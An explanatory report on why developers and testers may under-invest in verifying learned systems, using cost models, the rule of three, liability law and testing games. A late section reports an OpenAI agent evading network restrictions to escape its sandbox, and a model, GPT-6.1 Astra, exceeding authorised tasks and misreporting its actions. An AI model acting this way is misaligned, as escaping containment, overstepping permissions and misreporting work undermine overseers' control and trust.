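# Why developers and testers may put too little effort into verifying learned systems

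## What counts as testing a learned system too little?

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include the language models behind chatbots and much of the software that steers driverless cars. Someone has to find out how such a system behaves before its release, which takes time, money and skill. The people who pay for this work are often not the ones harmed when it falls short. Economics and game theory have models of such situations.

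One example of a learned system is a coding agent, a program built on a language model that takes a request in ordinary English and then edits files, runs commands and installs packages on the user's machine. The developer builds the agent and gains from its release. The tester, who may work inside or outside the developer's organisation, looks for faults. Many of the losses fall on other people, such as the company whose database the agent deletes and that company's customers, who never chose to use the agent. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give leaked access keys, deleted databases and malicious packages as examples of failures that a developer can fix or plan for once it knows of them. Undiscovered failures are a harder problem. The developer must either pay for more testing or release the agent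 with some of them still in it.

### The efficient level of testing

Under-investment in testing means putting in less effort than the efficient level, which is the level that minimizes the cost of testing plus the expected harm from the faults that remain. Expected harm is the chance of a failure times the size of the loss, and it counts everyone's losses, whoever ends up paying. The efficient level is below the maximum possible because testing delays release and each further week of it usually finds less than the week before. At the efficient level, the last unit of effort costs as much as the total harm it prevents.

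For example, suppose a coding agent has a 10% chance of containing one serious fault, which would do $8 million of damage after release. A week of testing costs $40,000 and has a detection probability, d, of 0.5, meaning an even chance of finding the fault if it is there. The developer repairs whatever the tester finds. Expected harm is $800,000 before testing, and each week of testing halves it.

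| Weeks of testing | Cost of testing | Expected harm left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| 1 | $40,000 | $400,000 | $440,000 |
| 2 | $80,000 | $200,000 | $280,000 |
| 3 | $120,000 | $100,000 | $220,000 |
| 4 | $160,000 | $50,000 | $210,000 |
| 5 | $200,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 |

The fourth week of testing costs $40,000 and prevents $50,000 of expected harm, so it is worth having. The fifth costs the same but prevents only $25,000. (Cost and benefit don't match exactly at the stopping point because testing is counted in whole weeks.) A developer that stops after two weeks under-invests, and the total expected loss to everyone is $70,000 compared with testing for four. The developer's own costs and benefits may be quite different, since it may pay for only a fraction of the harm, called its harm share.

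After four weeks of testing, there is still a 1 in 160 chance that the agent has the fault and nobody has found it. A fault found after release therefore does not by itself prove that the developer tested too little. It is some evidence, because the chance of missing the fault is four times as high, 1 in 40, when testing stops after two weeks. But a fair judgement has to consider what more testing would have cost and what people could reasonably have expected it to find at the time. A clean record is also weak evidence of diligence, because on average 39 of every 40 developers that stop after two weeks will release an agent without the fault and will look careful.

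### Why learned systems are costly to verify

The table is based on a tester who knows how likely a week's work is to find the fault, but testers of learned systems rarely know this.

With conventional software, a tester can often start from a specification, a statement of what the program must do for every permitted input. The specification for a sorting routine is short. The output must contain the same items as the input, in order. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) define a bug as any behaviour that departs from the specification, but acknowledge that correct behaviour in AI systems is often hard to state precisely. For example, nobody has written down what a coding agent must do to "tidy up this project" correctly for every project it might be given.

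Without a complete specification, testers need judgement to decide whether even a single output is acceptable. In research on driverless cars, an "oracle" is whatever judges a test drive a pass or a fail. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that some test methods treat safety as the absence of collisions while others also count traffic violations, so the same drive can pass under one method and fail under another. An oracle's passes and fails can also be misleading. Testers learn nothing about the autopilot when it fails because another vehicle cut in too late for any car to brake in time, or when it passes by driving through a green light without having to change speed, as a reckless driver would also do.

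Testers also cannot list every road scene or every request in English, so they usually test a sample. Machine learning developers commonly train a system on one set of data and test it on another. Kohli and colleagues point out that this measures average performance and can miss the worst case. They describe agents that matched human players on average at finding a goal in a maze but failed completely on some surprisingly simple mazes. Random sampling almost never found these mazes, but a search aimed at failures did. In related work, the same approach took minutes to find failures that random testing would have taken days to find or missed entirely.

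Testers of ordinary engineering products can infer some results without testing for them. If a bridge holds ten tonnes, for example, it will hold five. Testers cannot reliably make such inferences about driving systems. Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested eight open autopilots for two properties that most test methods assume: that an autopilot which passes a hard test will pass easier versions of it, and that an autopilot which completes a manoeuvre from one position will also complete it from the positions it passes through on the way. Most did not satisfy these properties, and the researchers concluded that strong enough guarantees for essential autopilot properties are impossible under the current state of the art.

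Retraining a learned system can change its behaviour anywhere, including on tasks that nobody meant to affect. When a programmer changes one function in a conventional program, by contrast, a tester can often trace which other parts depend on it and retest those. After retraining, the tester has to repeat at least some of the earlier tests to learn how many of the results still hold.

None of this shows that developers under-invest, because higher testing costs lower the efficient amount of testing as well as the actual amount. In the example above, a cost of $110,000 a week would justify two weeks of testing, not four. But the difficulty of testing does make a shortfall hard to see, because an outsider who cannot check the system cheaply usually cannot tell two weeks of work from four.

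### How much a clean test proves

One part of the cost has an exact formula. Suppose a system fails on a share p of its tasks, and a tester runs n independent trials without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely the clean run, so the tester can ask how high p could be before a clean run becomes a one-in-twenty event:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

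Under the rule of three, after n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the rule for medicine in 1983, and Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to use it when reporting series of operations with no serious complications. They recommend it for n above 30, though it is close even at n = 20, where it gives 15% and the exact answer is 14%.

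The same rule gives the number of trials needed to support a claimed failure rate. A tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a rate of at most one in a thousand, and about three million to support a rate of at most one in a million. If each session with a coding agent costs a dollar to run and judge, supporting the one-in-a-million claim costs $3 million for a single version of the agent. An agent with exactly that failure rate would still fail about ten times in ten million sessions.

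Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of language models. AdvBench, a public benchmark, has 520 prompts, and a model that gives no harmful answers to them has a rate of harmful answers bounded at about 0.57%. That bound is useful for common harms but nearly worthless for rare ones. A model with a true rate of one in a thousand is 0.77 times as likely to pass every prompt as a model with half that rate, so a perfect result should hardly change anyone's opinion about which rate is correct.

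Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, that driverless cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article on the report, a fleet must cover 275 million miles without a failure to support a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which matches the rule of three. Waymo, the robotaxi operator, reports that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. A fleet can therefore cover about that distance, but Waymo did so after release, with passengers on board and other people on the road. Its record is already informative about more common events. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers would have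 had over the same distance, a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. This is the company's own analysis, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

The rule of three rests on assumptions that learned systems strain:

- The trials are independent. A thousand rewordings of one request are closer to one trial than to a thousand.
- The trials resemble real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) warns that existing test cases often follow some other distribution, and proposes weighting the results by how often each class of case should occur in practice.
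- The system stays the same throughout, which retraining breaks.
- The tester recognises every failure. A judge that misses half of them turns 3/n into 6/n.
- The tester does not restart the count until luck provides a clean run. If the true rate is exactly 3/n, a run of n trials comes out clean about 5% of the time. A developer that answers each failure with a useless repair and begins again has better than even odds of a clean run within 14 attempts.

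Li and colleagues' method puts an upper limit on the chance that the next session will show a new kind of failure. The developer can check this limit after every session and stop testing once it is low enough, without invalidating the guarantee. The method still requires a way to decide what counts as a failure and what counts as a new kind.

The bound is also easy to misread as an estimate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson stress in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* that 3/n is a worst case and that the likeliest rate is much closer to zero. Developers also usually know something about a system before they test it. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that nobody would build a vehicle without abundant precautions, so the sensible question is how much the driving adds to people's existing confidence. Skilled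 testing can also provide far more evidence per trial. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a single failed attempt at an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones yields as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts from a passive benchmark aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm. A developer that has not run the three million trials required for one kind of proof has therefore not necessarily tested too little.

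### Choices that depend on each other

How much effort a developer puts into testing may depend on what it expects the tester to do, and the tester's effort may depend on what it expects of the developer. Game theory studies such choices. Its basic tool is the payoff matrix, a table with one player's options as rows and the other's as columns. Each cell lists what the two players get, with the row player first. In *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, Osborne (2004) works through Matching Pennies, a game in which each player shows one side of a coin. The row player wins a dollar from the column player if the sides match and pays the column player a dollar if they differ.

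| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A dominant choice is best for a player whatever the other player does. Neither player has one here, because Row wants the two choices to match and Column wants them to differ. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. No cell of this table is a Nash equilibrium, because the loser in each cell would gain by showing the other side.

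The game has an equilibrium once the players can choose at random. Suppose Column shows heads with probability q. Row then expects q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. If one payoff is larger, Row will always choose that side, and Column can exploit that. The payoffs are equal only at q = 1/2, and by the same reasoning Row must also show heads with probability 1/2. In this mixed equilibrium, each player randomises with the probabilities that leave the other indifferent. Osborne explains that it applies equally well to a large population in which half the players always show heads and half always show tails.

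Oddly, changing one player's rewards in a mixed equilibrium shifts the other player's behaviour. Suppose Row now receives 3 instead of 1 when both show heads, and nothing else changes. If Column shows heads with probability q, Row expects 4q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails, so q must be 1/3 to keep Row indifferent. Row still shows heads with probability 1/2, because Column's payoffs haven't changed.

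The prisoner's dilemma has a quite different structure. In the version told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the police hold two bank robbers in separate cells, and a prosecutor makes each the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a lesser charge. With higher numbers for better outcomes:

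| | Column: silent | Column: confess |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: silent** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row: confess** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner stays silent, a player gets 3 by confessing and 2 by staying silent. If the partner confesses, the player gets 1 by confessing and 0 by staying silent. Confessing is the dominant strategy for both, so both confess and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 2 each if both had stayed silent. Mutual confession is the game's only Nash equilibrium. The general form replaces the numbers with letters: T for the temptation to confess alone, R for the reward of joint silence, P for the punishment when both confess and S for the "sucker" who stays silent alone. Any game with T > R > P > S for both players is a prisoner's dilemma, including the game between developer and tester that has this payoff structure. Each player needs to know only its own payoffs, but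 the argument assumes that the players cannot make a binding agreement and that they play once. If they play repeatedly with no fixed end, the threat of later punishment can sustain cooperation.

The matrix counts only the players' payoffs. Joint silence is the better outcome for the two robbers, but it may not be better for the bank. Similarly, a developer and a tester could settle on the outcome that suits them both and still test less than the people harmed by failures need.

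## Why would a developer acting alone stop testing too early?

A developer that does all its own testing doesn't have to second-guess a tester, but it still has to choose a release date. Researchers have modelled that choice for ordinary software since the 1970s, usually by looking for the date that minimizes the developer's costs. *Game and Decision Models for Software Testing* (Ruggeri and Soyer, 2017) reviews these models. They count other people's losses only if the developer has to pay for them, which is their main weakness for this report but also makes them informative.

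### The cheapest release date

One common version adds up the cost of testing, the cost of repairs before release and the cost of repairs after it:

E(t) = c₁t + c₂m(t) + c₃[m(T) − m(t)]

Here t is the number of weeks of testing and c₁ is the cost of each week. The function m(t) is the number of faults the developer expects to find by week t. A repair costs c₂ during testing and a larger amount, c₃, after release. The product's life ends at week T, so m(T) − m(t) is the number of faults expected to turn up in use.

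One more week of testing costs c₁. It also lets the developer repair some faults at the lower price, saving c₃ − c₂ on each. The number of faults found in that week is roughly m′(t), the slope of m at that point. The developer's costs are lowest when the expense and the saving are equal:

m′(t) = c₁/(c₃ − c₂)

Testing tends to find the easy faults early, so the rate at which it finds faults, m′(t), falls over time. The developer should keep testing until that rate drops to the stopping threshold.

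For example, suppose a coding agent contains 100 faults and testing finds 10% of the remaining faults per week. A week of testing costs $10,000, and a repair costs $1,000 before release and $6,000 after. The developer minimizes its own costs by stopping when testing finds only 10,000/5,000 = 2 faults a week, which happens after 16 weeks, with 20 faults left. Suppose each remaining fault also costs users $20,000. If the developer had to pay that too, c₃ would be $26,000, and it would keep testing until it found only 0.4 faults a week, which would take 32 weeks and leave 4 faults. Stopping at 16 weeks saves the developer about $81,000 but costs users an extra $320,000.

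The same formula therefore gives the efficient date if c₃ covers everyone's losses, but a date that is too early if it covers only the developer's. A fuller version by Li, Xie and Ng, which Ruggeri and Soyer also describe, includes a separate charge for failures after release but counts repairs only within a warranty period. A fault that first appears after the warranty ends adds nothing to the repair bill, however much damage it does. Other versions minimize cost subject to a minimum level of reliability, so the amount of testing depends largely on who sets that minimum.

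All these versions need a forecast of m(t), and Ruggeri and Soyer note that errors in the forecast or in the costs can shift the recommended date. The forecast is harder for learned systems because retraining a system to remove one fault may introduce others. The rate of discovery may therefore not fall steadily, and a week in which testers find few faults is weaker evidence that few remain.

### The harm share

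How far the developer falls short depends on its harm share, λ. Suppose that n tests cost kn, where k is the cost of one test, and leave expected harm of A/n. Doubling the number of tests then halves the harm. (The rule of three has the same pattern, since twice as many clean trials support a failure rate half as high.) The total cost to everyone is kn + A/n, but the developer's own cost is

kn + λA/n.

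One more test costs k and saves the developer about λA/n². The two are equal at

n = √(λA/k).

If A/k is 1,000,000, a developer that pays for all the harm runs 1,000 tests. The table shows results for developers that pay a smaller share, with costs in multiples of k.

| Harm share λ | Tests run | Cost of testing | Expected harm left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
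| 0.25 | 500 | 500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| 0.04 | 200 | 200 | 5,000 | 5,200 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 |

A developer that pays for 4% of the harm runs 200 tests. The 800 tests it skips would have cost 800 and prevented 4,000 in harm.

Because of the square root, cutting the share to a quarter only halves the testing. Under other assumptions about testing, the amount can fall more sharply. In the earlier example of a coding agent with a possible $8 million fault, each week of testing costs $40,000 and halves the expected harm. A developer with a harm share of 4% would not test that agent at all, since the first week would save it only $16,000. A developer with a share between 20% and 40% would stop after two weeks, although four would be efficient.

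A developer can also test too much, because testing delays release and people go without the system's benefits in the meantime. If a test costs the developer k and society k*, the efficient number of tests is √(A/k*), and the developer under-invests only if λ is less than k/k*. For example, if delay makes each test twice as costly to society as to the developer, a developer that pays for half the harm (λ = 1/2) tests exactly the right amount. The delay matters more for a system that would replace something more dangerous, such as a driverless car that is already safer than the average driver, than for a coding agent whose users already have similar agents.

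### Liability and its limits

The obvious remedy is to make the developer pay for the damage its system causes. In *When Engineering Meets Economics*, Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser review how economists have applied this idea to driverless cars. Courts in the United States and many other countries can choose between two basic rules. Strict liability makes a party pay for all the damage it causes, while a fault-based rule makes it pay only if it also failed to take due care.

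If every victim recovers in full, strict liability sets λ to 1, and the developer in the table runs 1,000 tests. A fault-based rule can produce the same result if the court treats 1,000 tests as due care. A developer that runs them spends 1,000 and owes nothing. A developer that falls short pays for its testing plus its share of the harm, which together come to at least 2,000√λ. Compliance is cheaper whenever λ is above 0.25, so the fault-based rule still works when victims recover only a third of their losses. But unlike strict liability, it requires the court to know how many tests were worth running and how many the developer ran, and outsiders find both hard to establish for a learned system. Di and colleagues point out that a fault-based rule also often leaves the victims of a careful party with nothing.

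Under either rule, a developer can't pay more than it has. If a developer has $2 million in assets and its agent does $8 million of damage, it pays at most a quarter of the harm, even under strict liability with perfect courts. With a harm share of 0.25, it stops testing after two weeks. Compulsory insurance would compensate the victims, but it would restore the incentive to test only if the insurer could observe the testing and set the premium accordingly. Legal economists have also considered making another party pay the rest of a claim when the party that is liable first runs out of money. Under such a rule, a large company that supplies a language model could have to pay for the failures of a small firm that built a product on it, which would give the supplier a reason to care how the small firm tests.

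Liability also requires someone to connect the harm to the system. Suppose a coding agent leaks an access key and a thief uses it six months later. The company that loses its data may never learn where the key came from. If one victim in five can trace their loss, and those victims recover a fifth of their losses on average, λ is 0.04. In principle, courts could raise damages to make up for victims who never sue, but larger awards would bankrupt more developers. Better records address the problem more directly. Di and colleagues recommend event recorders and logs that let investigators reconstruct what a driverless car sensed and did before a crash.

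When several parties contribute to an accident, λ also depends on how the law divides liability among them. Di and colleagues describe a proposal by Guerra and colleagues in which the manufacturer pays whenever the operator and the victim both took due care. Under certain conditions, this gives everyone efficient incentives. Shavell has proposed making the owners of driverless cars strictly liable for every accident involving their car, with damages paid to the state instead of the victims. In his model, this leads owners to choose the right level of safety per trip and the right number of trips, though Di and colleagues call the rule somewhat unrealistic.

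### Racing a rival

So far, the only cost of waiting has been the cost of testing. A developer with a competitor also risks losing the sale. Ruggeri and Soyer describe a game by Zeephongsekul and Chiera (1995) in which two firms make software for the same purpose and each chooses when to release it. If firm 1 releases at time t, it has a chance S₁(t) of selling its product. This chance is zero at the start, when the software is too unreliable, rises to a single peak and falls back to zero at time T, when the software is obsolete. Firm 1 charges a price v₁ and has expected costs E₁(t) of the kind described above. If it releases at time x and its rival releases at time y, its expected profit is

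M₁(x, y) = v₁S₁(x) − E₁(x) when x < y

M₁(x, y) = v₁[1 − S₂(y)]S₁(x) − E₁(x) when x > y

and firm 2's profit has the same form. The only difference between the two lines is the factor 1 − S₂(y), the chance that the rival released first and failed to make the sale. A firm that tests for longer than its rival multiplies its expected revenue by this factor, however good its product has become in the meantime.

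Suppose, as a made-up example, that each of two firms has a chance of a sale that follows a parabola, rising from zero at the start to 60% in week 20 and falling back to zero in week 40, and that costs are the same for every release date. A firm without a rival would release in week 20. But if its rival is going to release in week 12, when the rival's chance of a sale is about 50%, a firm that waits until week 20 has only a 30% chance. Releasing just before week 12 would raise that to about 50%. The rival can reason the same way, so each firm gains by releasing slightly earlier than the other until about week 8, when going first is worth no more than letting the rival go first and waiting until week 20. The firms need not settle on week 8, since a firm whose rival has decided to wait can also wait a little. But competition tends to push them to test less than either would alone.

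Zeephongsekul and Chiera's game exaggerates the penalty for being late. Ruggeri and Soyer note that one firm's sale rules out the other's, which fits a market with a single customer who buys once, but companies that use coding agents can switch to a better one next month. In the game, each firm also knows the other's chances of a sale at every date, which Ruggeri and Soyer consider sometimes unrealistic. Competition can also reward testing when buyers recognise quality, because an unreliable product is then hard to sell and the peak of S comes later. But buyers of learned systems can observe speed and price more easily than rare failures, and they have little reason to pay for the safety of outsiders.

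When a regulator decides how safe a system must be before release, a manufacturer can't bring the release forward by stopping tests early. Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, argue that policymakers are likely to set this standard for systems that can injure people, leaving manufacturers to decide how to test them. In their model, a manufacturer gets a reward once the evidence makes it sufficiently probable that the rate of hazardous events is below a set limit, and it incurs a penalty for each event during testing. The manufacturer may still give up before reaching that point. If the reward equals the penalty for one event, and past tests have produced one event in every 20, a single round of more than 20 further tests can't be worthwhile, because the expected penalties would exceed the reward. Giving up is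 sensible when the tests take place on public roads and the system looks dangerous.

### Shortcuts under a deadline

A company's testing effort also depends on employees, who bear even less of the harm than the company does. Robert Austin modelled programmers deciding whether to admit that they cannot meet a deadline, and the blog post *A prisoner's dilemma when agreeing to a management schedule* (2019) summarises his model. Two programmers hope for promotion, and each has a deadline that has probability p of being impossible to meet. A programmer with an impossible deadline can ask for more time and do high-quality work, or take shortcuts and deliver on schedule. Asking carries a penalty C because it makes the programmer look less deserving. Shortcuts may cause trouble later, so they carry a penalty Q₁ if only one programmer takes them and a larger penalty Q₂ if both do, but both penalties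 are smaller than C.

The results in the post follow if a programmer pays C only when asking alone. Suppose both have a policy of asking when they need to. The other programmer also has an impossible deadline with probability p, so the expected penalty for asking is (1 − p)C. Taking shortcuts instead would cost Q₁. Honest requests are therefore an equilibrium only if

p ≥ 1 − Q₁/C.

When both take shortcuts, each has an expected penalty of pQ₂ + (1 − p)Q₁. This is always less than C, the penalty for being the only one to ask, so both taking shortcuts is an equilibrium at every value of p.

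With C = 10, Q₁ = 2, Q₂ = 6 and p = 0.7, the expected penalties for a programmer whose own deadline is impossible are as follows, with the row player's penalty listed first. Lower numbers are better.

| | Column: ask for time | Column: take shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: ask for time** | 3, 3 | 10, 2 |
| **Row: take shortcuts** | 2, 10 | 4.8, 4.8 |

With these penalties, this is a prisoner's dilemma when p is between about 0.57 and 0.8, and each programmer does better by taking shortcuts whatever the other does. Above 0.8, impossible deadlines are so common that a programmer who asks for more time will probably not be the only one, so each does best to be honest if the other is. Below 0.57, both programmers are better off if both take shortcuts than if both are honest, because a programmer who asked for more time would usually be the only one asking.

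The post suggests more generous deadlines, a smaller penalty for asking, and code reviews, which make a lone shortcut more likely to be discovered. In the example, raising Q₁ from 2 to 4 is enough to make honest requests stable at p = 0.7. The post also concludes that the analysis has no practical use, because nobody has reasonable estimates of the penalties. That is fair if the aim is to set a schedule, but the model is a useful reminder that managers may sincerely want more testing and not get it, because employees who skip it have good reason to keep quiet.

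### What programmers report

Straubinger and Fraser (2023), in *A Survey on What Developers Think About Testing*, put 21 questions to 284 professional programmers, whom they recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. More than 80% spent less than 40% of their working time on testing, and over 44% spent less than 20%. Even so, about 60% thought their current project had enough testing. When the researchers asked what they would prefer, 42% wanted to test more, 34% wanted to test less and about 24% were satisfied. (One passage in the paper swaps the last two figures.)

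Respondents who thought their projects needed more testing often blamed a lack of time and resources, or companies that put other work first. Nearly 60% of all respondents said they would test more if they got more recognition for it. One wrote that managers take an interest only after a major bug has disrupted the business, and another that whatever the customer does not notice or pay for gets neglected. These comments fit a company with a low harm share. But the most common reason for wanting to test less, given in 70 answers, was that the respondent disliked testing or preferred to write code. Only 21 mentioned deadlines or more important work, and 30 mentioned the lack of a working test process.

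The survey is limited as evidence of under-investment. The respondents reported on themselves, about a quarter lived in Portugal, and 31% were students, many with part-time jobs. Programmers may also want to test more even when more testing wouldn't be worth the cost. Straubinger and Fraser did not ask who bears the losses when the software fails, so their results cannot distinguish a company that tests too little from one that has sensibly decided its product doesn't need more testing.

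Evidence about learned systems comes from code as well as from answers. In *Understanding Machine Learning Testing in Practice*, Cannavale, Pontillo and colleagues searched 398 active open-source projects that train their own models. They found 2,018 files of machine-learning tests in only 146 of the projects, though the search will have missed some. A language model sorted the files by main purpose and labelled 46% as smoke tests, which check little more than that the system runs without crashing. Only 67 files tested whether a model responds consistently when its input changes in a way that shouldn't matter, and just one tested a model against inputs designed to fool it.

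Cannavale and colleagues also surveyed 100 practitioners in 2025, again through Prolific. Of these, 78% agreed that thorough testing takes a lot of computing power and 77% that testers lack a clear way to judge whether outputs are correct. Asked why they don't use specialised testing tools, 40% said they preferred their own checks, 36% said the tools fit poorly with their existing systems and 34% cited a lack of support from their organisation.

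The survey answers don't always match the code. In the survey, 59% said they test against deliberately misleading inputs at least once a month, while the search found almost no such tests. Respondents may have exaggerated, but many work in industry, where practice may differ from open-source projects, and some tests never end up in a project's test files. The language model's sorting of the files was also rough. When two of the researchers checked 35 files by hand, they chose the same label as the model for 17, although they considered most of its other choices defensible. Errors of this size probably don't account for the large gap between smoke tests and all the more demanding kinds. But the gap doesn't prove that developers test too little, since the more demanding tests may take more effort than they are worth.

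### Pauses at the AI laboratories

The companies that build the most capable AI models compete intensely and risk much larger failures. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The release game offers a simple explanation, since a firm may lose the market by waiting when a rival is close behind but loses little when it has a long lead. But Anthropic might have made the same change for the public's benefit if it believed that pausing while others continued would put a less careful company in front. Either motive could lead to this policy, so we can't infer from the policy which one Anthropic had.

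OpenAI's conduct later that year seems to be evidence to the contrary. Heath's (2026) *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* reports that over the summer the company paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. On September 20, an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. The company expects to need more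 pauses as the technology develops, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*.

OpenAI also gave up a planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after the model exceeded its authorised tasks in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." According to Mint, the model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

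These decisions are evidence against the idea that competition always forces a developer to release whatever it has. They are weaker evidence of how hard developers look for faults, because in each case OpenAI was responding to a failure that was already known. A company that releases a system with a known fault risks lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity, so its harm share is probably much higher than for a fault that nobody has found. A developer could therefore be strict about known faults and still spend too little on finding others.

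A developer's decision to keep testing also depends on how much it would lose by waiting. As Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the cancellation, so it had other new products to sell. Altman and Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, had both called for slower development that month. If a company expects its rivals to slow down as well, it has less to lose from a delay. The decisions that become public are also a biased sample, because companies have reason to announce a pause and little reason to announce that they cut a test short.

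The September pause produced one piece of evidence about the stopping rule. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and misconfigured services that let them reach the live internet. If a search of under two weeks finds several serious faults, m′(t) was still high when the search began. That suggests OpenAI had stopped looking too early, unless such searches are very expensive or the faults would have done little harm. But this account comes from OpenAI, and the agents may have been much better at finding these faults than any tester the company could have used a few months earlier.

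## Is testing a prisoner's dilemma between developer and tester?

A developer that pays for none of the harm from its system has no financial reason to look for faults. One remedy is to pay someone else to look for them. The Dutch computer scientist Loe Feijs modelled this arrangement in 2001 as the Idealized Testing Game. The developer, which Feijs calls the implementer, earns a reward if the test verdict is PASS, and the tester earns the same reward if it is FAIL. Each chooses between poor work and quality work without seeing the other's choice. Ruggeri and Soyer explain that the choices are simultaneous because the tester, to shorten the project, writes test cases from the specification while the developer is still building the system.

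The payoffs are as follows, with the developer's first.

| | Tester: poor | Tester: quality |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer: poor** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Developer: quality** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the tester does poor work, the developer gets 3 from quality work and 2 from poor work. If the tester does quality work, the developer gets 1 from quality work and 0 from poor work. The tester's payoffs follow the same pattern. Quality work is therefore the dominant choice for both, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to do quality work. Each then gets 1, although each would get 2 if both did poor work.

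This is a prisoner's dilemma in which poor work corresponds to staying silent and quality work to confessing. The players "cooperate" by both doing a bad job, so the customer gets a well-built, well-tested system because they fail to cooperate. Austin's programmers with impossible deadlines could also be in a prisoner's dilemma, but their dominant choice was to take shortcuts. To predict whether a developer and a tester will do too little, we therefore need to know which choice is dominant as well as that the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

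These payoffs don't depend on λ, the share of the harm that the developer pays for. A developer that pays for none of the harm still does quality work, because it loses the reward if the result is FAIL. A tester who profits from finding faults can therefore give the developer some of the same incentive as liability law, and can do so before anyone gets hurt.

### From verdicts to payoffs

The payoffs depend on how often each combination of work leads to a PASS. One simple set of assumptions produces exactly these numbers. Suppose a coding agent has two parts, one that edits files and one that installs packages. A developer who does poor work leaves an obvious fault in one part, while a developer who does quality work leaves only a subtle one. A tester who does poor work runs simple tests on one part, which will find an obvious fault there but never a subtle one. A tester who does quality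 work runs simple tests on both parts and tests one of them in depth, and the in-depth tests will find a subtle fault in that part.

The rows of the verdict table give the quality of the developer's work and the location of the fault. The columns give the quality of the tester's work and the part the tester focuses on.

| | Poor: files | Poor: packages | Quality: files | Quality: packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
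| **Poor: files** | FAIL | PASS | FAIL | FAIL |
| **Poor: packages** | PASS | FAIL | FAIL | FAIL |
| **Quality: files** | PASS | PASS | FAIL | PASS |
| **Quality: packages** | PASS | PASS | PASS | FAIL |

When both do poor work, the verdicts have the structure of Matching Pennies. The tester wins if it tests the part that contains the fault, and the developer wins if it tests a different part. If each part is equally likely, half the verdicts are PASS. The same is true when both do quality work. When only one does quality work, that player always wins.

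Suppose the reward is 4 and the extra cost of quality work is 1. If both do poor work, each wins the reward half the time and averages 2. If both do quality work, each still wins half the time but bears the extra cost, and so averages 1. If only one does quality work, that player gets 4 − 1 = 3 and the other gets nothing.

The total reward is 4 in every cell, because one player or the other always wins it. Working harder can change who wins but can't add to the total, so effort only lowers the pair's combined payoff, which is 4 if neither does quality work, 3 if one does and 2 if both do. The table leaves out the customer's losses. Since joint quality work leaves the pair two units worse off than joint poor work, it is better for the developer, tester and customer combined only if it prevents more than two units of harm. If the faults are trivial, competition for the reward leads to too much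 testing.

A manager who sees only the pass rate also can't tell whether both players did poor work or both did quality work, because half the systems pass in either case. Yet every system that passes has an obvious fault when both do poor work, and only a subtle one when both do quality work.

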